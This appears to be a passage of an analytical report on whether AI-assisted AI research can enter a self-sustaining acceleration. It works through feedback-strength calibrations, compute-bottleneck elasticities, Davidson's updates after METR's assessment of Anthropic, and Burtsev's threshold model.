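The forecast is very different if AI's help grows more slowly. If three successive steps instead raise the pace from twice the old rate to three, four and then five times that rate, they take 6, 4 and 3 months. Progress after 13 months is then five times as fast as it used to be, which is extremely rapid but not explosive. If AI's help stops growing, the pace stays at twice the old rate and every step takes 6 months. METR observed roughly one doubling, which fits all three cases.

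Lifland and colleagues also expect the acceleration to continue. They calculate that a 1.7-times speed-up from AI puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research rapidly automates itself. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

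The change in their forecasts shows how much the assessment surprised them, but it is not independent evidence, because the forecasts start from METR's central estimates. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, separately extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data on AI's role in research. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 if a recent trend continues.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important support for the faster forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

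dprkay suggests some limits that outsiders can examine. Spending on inference by OpenAI's heaviest users doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day for the researcher at the 90th percentile. Even if the company's real costs are a tenth of customer prices, that is nearly $190,000 over 250 working days, and four more doublings would bring it to $3 million. Better efficiency could postpone the problem, perhaps by only a few months in dprkay's view. Reinforcement learning may also have taken such a large share of training compute that the share can't double again.

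These limits restrict how fast labs can add computing power, but a better model could still do more useful research on the same chips. Cotra's extrapolation therefore depends mainly on whether models can improve faster than research gets harder.

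## When a speed-up can sustain itself

AI can double a lab's pace of research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a lab has long tripled its algorithmic efficiency every year, and a better AI model doubles that growth rate. The lab then stops hiring and buying chips. Progress slows as new ideas get harder to find, but it also speeds up as each efficiency gain makes the lab's AI more useful. The table shows the lab's pace as a multiple of its pace before the new model. At a feedback strength of 1, the two effects cancel out.

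| Strength of feedback | At the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.56 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

In the second row, AI becomes more useful all year, but progress falls back to its old pace. Progress keeps speeding up only if the feedback is stronger than 1. The exact figures assume a return to research of 1 and no duplication of effort.

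### The three-factor condition

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three elasticities. Progress keeps accelerating if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The condition follows from the law of motion for research, in which the growth rate of efficiency is

g_A = R^λ × A^(−β)

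Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency A raises capability by y per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises research effort R by x per cent. If all outside inputs stay constant, R grows in proportion to A^(xy), so

g_A = A^(λxy − β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λxy is greater than β. Dividing by β gives (λ/β) × x × y > 1, where λ/β is the return to research derived earlier.

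For a fully automated lab, the condition was a return above 1. In that special case, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so x × y is 1. While people still do much of the work, the same doubling usually adds less research effort. The condition also assumes a fixed supply of chips, so it leaves out any feedback through revenue and investment.

### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use their estimate of 1 for the return to research. For the response of capability, they use 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2 = 4.5 points. The 6.5 comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute, and using it here assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it implies a gain of 17.6 points a year, close to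 the 16.6 in Epoch AI's trend for the best models.

The missing factor is how much research effort each point of capability adds. The threshold is

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

For the speed-up to sustain itself, each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate doubles research effort, just enough to double efficiency again as quickly as before. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

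There is almost no direct evidence on this factor, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9 per cent a point, which gives the feedback strength of 0.56 in the table above. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken an uplift of almost twelvefold.

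The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff judged their own productivity and labour is only one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one half, a fourfold increase in labour productivity only doubles research effort. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Strength of feedback |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Return to research of 0.54 | 0.30 |
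| Return to research of 1.2 | 0.68 |
| Return to research of 1.9 | 1.07 |
| Doubling efficiency adds 3 ECI points | 0.38 |
| Doubling efficiency adds 6 ECI points | 0.75 |
| Fourfold uplift only doubles research effort | 0.28 |

The low return of 0.54 comes from the bottom of the confidence interval for algorithmic progress. The higher returns come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At 1.9, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent a point, so even the existing estimate of 9 per cent would exceed it. Chan, Winter and colleagues still judged that productivity gains had not reached the threshold by September 2026, but they thought newer systems were probably getting close. How much capability would respond is also uncertain, because methods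 that work better at scale would raise it less if training compute stopped growing.

The average over 16 points may also hide a rising trend. If the first eight points had raised uplift to only 1.3, the last eight would have had to multiply it by about 3.1 to reach fourfold, and the strength over those last eight would be 0.91. Cunningham and colleagues expect each additional point to have a larger effect, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

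The calibration also predates METR's November findings about Anthropic, whose staff informally reported a twelvefold uplift in the autumn, three times the figure for March. At the recent pace of 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 17 points in those seven months. If AECI and ECI points are worth about the same, that is an uplift of roughly 7 per cent a point, slightly less than before. On these figures, the models' usefulness grew quickly mainly because they gained points quickly. The self-reports are too unreliable to rule out that the feedback is strengthening, but they don't raise the estimate above the threshold.

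These figures could understate the feedback because they omit a second loop. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute needed to run models, so the same chips support more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the first and could push the total above 1 even if neither would be enough alone. They think the second loop is weak at present, because AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun found little more to improve after a few thousand dollars of spending.

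### Better researchers and more of them

Treating AI's contribution to research as one quantity implies that enough weak researchers can replace a very good one. Tadepalli finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. His model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

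Neither automating more research tasks nor getting more work out of each chip is enough alone to sustain a speed-up. With the model's main settings, if AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold, because the other half would still depend on people. If AI could do every task but got no more work out of each chip, the lab's fixed stock of chips would support a fixed number of AI researchers, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

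A speed-up can sustain itself only if the returns to capability and efficiency both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, using the growth of METR's time horizon, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When he varied all the inputs within their uncertainty, 49 per cent of simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration. This happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Whether a speed-up sustains itself therefore depends mostly on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, for which published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

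This result is compatible with a present feedback strength of 0.56. Tadepalli's condition describes where progress is heading as AI takes over more tasks, while the September calibration covers the period since early 2025. Feedback could be too weak now and become strong enough later. But Tadepalli's model covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI, so a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could still prevent the acceleration.

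### Growth spurts

The feedback can also exceed 1 for a while and then weaken, because any of the three factors can change. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. One cause is that AI may improve some kinds of algorithm but not others. If training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, it can't reduce the total below 50 units.

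| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Total compute needed | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 10× | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100× | 50.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

The first tenfold improvement nearly doubles overall efficiency. A second tenfold improvement to the same process adds only 9 per cent. Progress stalls unless AI can also improve the other process.

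A method can also approach a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on chips already uses half of their capacity, improvements can at most double its efficiency. Filtering pretraining text may have a similar limit. By contrast, labs are only beginning to learn how to build good tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design them.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test. If so, an early spurt would be weak evidence of how long the acceleration will last, because AI would be using up the improvements it is best suited to make.

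### Narrow and broad acceleration

Algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating even if AI's usefulness elsewhere does not. The feedback loop requires only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, which determine AI's effect on the economy, may depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that answers are easy to check in programming and mathematics, but that in biology AI may have to rely on slower and more expensive real-world feedback.

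Suppose three successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and raise a broad capability score by 4.5, 3 and 2 points. Efficiency is accelerating, but growth in broad capability slows from 4.5 points a year to 4.0 and then 3.6. To rule out such a slowdown, a lab would have to show that successive doublings of efficiency keep bringing similar gains in broad capability.

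Some of the evidence from 2026 is consistent with a narrow acceleration. OpenAI's models became much better at predicting the company's code without a matching acceleration in the ECI, and discoveries sped up most clearly in computer security and mathematics. But narrow progress could spread to other areas. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that discovers how to learn from far less data while optimising benchmark scores. Such models might then improve quickly at tasks with little data.

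### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The most discussed objection to self-sustaining acceleration is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a lab's AI labour grows a thousandfold while it keeps the same number of chips, most of the new AI researchers may have nothing to run their experiments on.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing and labs respond by using 2 per cent more computing for each researcher, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu derived the conditions for explosive progress once AI could fully replace human researchers, assuming a fixed supply of chips.

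| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Return to research above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Return to research × weight of labour above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises |

Below 1, the supply of experiments caps research effort, however much labour the lab adds. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because it would let even a constant number of human researchers produce an explosion.

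The two elasticity estimates, about 2.6 for computing measured in operations and about zero for full-size experiments, fall on opposite sides of 1. Operations became much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs bought so many more operations that wages fell as a share of spending, as we would expect if computing can replace labour. But as the largest models grew, the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and wages still fell as a share of spending. This suggests that labs could not replace experiments with people. At an elasticity of zero, extra AI labour would add nothing without more experiments.

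We can't tell from the data which estimate is right, and the higher one is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and below 1, to 0.89, when computing prices are calculated another way.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on software intelligence explosions, had argued against the objection a few months earlier in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025). He was answering a version based on elasticities from other industries, such as the figure of about 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing. The table shows what such figures imply for a lab with fixed experimental compute, if labour and compute start out equally important.

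| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up | Labour needed for 2× the pace | Labour needed for 3× the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× | No amount | No amount |
| 0.67 | 4× | 5.8× | 42× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 4.5× | 12× |
| 1 | No limit | 4× | 9× |

Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible for AI research, because unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every part of the software. Estimates from factories mostly measure the short-run effect of adding more workers of the same kind, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster, and labs could reorganise their work around them.

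He also argues that experiments, rather than computing power, are the scarce input. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Labour and experiments then both grow, so neither has to hold back the other. This argument fails if only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative, because the efficiency gain then makes those runs more capable without allowing more of them. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. A commenter objected that individual labs may have kept running many of them by spending more on research as their training runs grew.

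The same discussion produced a stronger argument against low elasticities. Computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become so scarce relative to computing that extra computing was almost worthless, yet labs were still eager to buy both. Davidson accepted this as evidence against the simple version of the bottleneck, but thought it was weaker if the relevant input was the number of large experiments, which had changed much less.

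His best guess was an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which would let progress accelerate for a long time before the bottleneck slowed it. He put the chance of effective compute growing 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. He based that probability largely on his judgement and conversations with AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues, writing after Whitfill and Wu's estimates appeared, still call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but nobody knows the limits of this approach.

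### Davidson's update after METR's assessment

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. METR's assessment of Anthropic gave Davidson new evidence on each stage. In the three-factor condition, the first two stages together make up the factor for how research effort responds to capability, and the third stage combines the other two factors.

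Davidson has changed his mind most about the labour that better models supply, which he now thinks responds much more strongly to capability than he had believed. Anthropic's AI labour grew quickly while its capability score rose by what used to be about two years' worth of progress. He would have expected that much growth in labour to require a larger rise in capability. Based on the staff's own reports, this responsiveness is still below the threshold, at about half of what the September calibration requires.

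Davidson only slightly raised his estimate of how much extra labour increases total effort. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps. In the first version of his post, six days earlier, he wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views. He weakened that claim in the revised version, because the doubling doesn't show whether bottlenecks would cap progress at several times today's pace.

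The table above shows why he was right to be cautious. Doubling the pace takes 5.8 times as much labour at an elasticity of 0.67 and four times as much at an elasticity of 1, and nobody can measure uplift precisely enough to tell these apart. If algorithms had to improve three times as fast to double overall progress, the figures would be 42 times and nine times. The twelvefold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff would then be evidence for a weaker bottleneck, but only if it is accurate.

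Davidson also thinks that research effort produces somewhat more progress than he had believed, because METR attributed part of the speed-up to causes other than AI. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise this estimate further, unless faster growth in the company's hiring or experimental compute explains the faster progress.

He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that it "could still go either way". He is more confident that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had expected. In his first version, he estimated that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, even without further acceleration.

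### Passing the threshold before the curves show it

A lab could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration without any visible change in its progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, proposes a threshold number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

threshold number = potential gain × share that reaches the next system / rate at which research gets harder

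Suppose a small improvement in AI could make research 10 per cent more productive, but only 60 per cent of this benefit remains after testing, training and deployment. If the same improvement makes further progress 5 per cent harder, the threshold number is 0.10 × 0.6 / 0.05 = 1.2. This is above 1, so small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If progress becomes 8 per cent harder, the number is 0.75 and small gains shrink. A lab could therefore cross the threshold by raising the 60 per cent share, through better testing and use of AI's ideas, even if its models did not improve.

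Amplification is slow when the threshold number is just above 1. With a threshold number of 1.1 and a delay of six months before an improvement speeds up research, the effect of a small gain can grow in a year to at most 1.1² = 1.21 times its original size. METR's estimate for Anthropic would be too uncertain to detect a change of this size.

The delay also limits faster growth. More computing power can speed up each stage of research, but a better model cannot help until its training finishes, which can take months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without this.

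Burtsev's simulations place human-level AI at 50 per cent of the way to the limit of current research methods, and superintelligence at 80 per cent. The threshold number rises at first but eventually falls below 1 in every scenario, because research gets harder as the limit approaches.

| Highest threshold number | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 96.0 |
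| 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the settings to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts. In the model, even feedback that stays far below the threshold brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. When the number barely exceeds 1, the self-amplifying period ends well before human-level AI, but the lab keeps the lead it gained. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another such period.

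Nobody has yet measured the quantities in Burtsev's formula. A lab could begin by having similar teams do the same research with successive models, as METR did in its pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. It could then track how many of the resulting improvements reach the next model. It would have to repeat this over several generations to learn whether the gains are growing faster than the difficulty of finding more.
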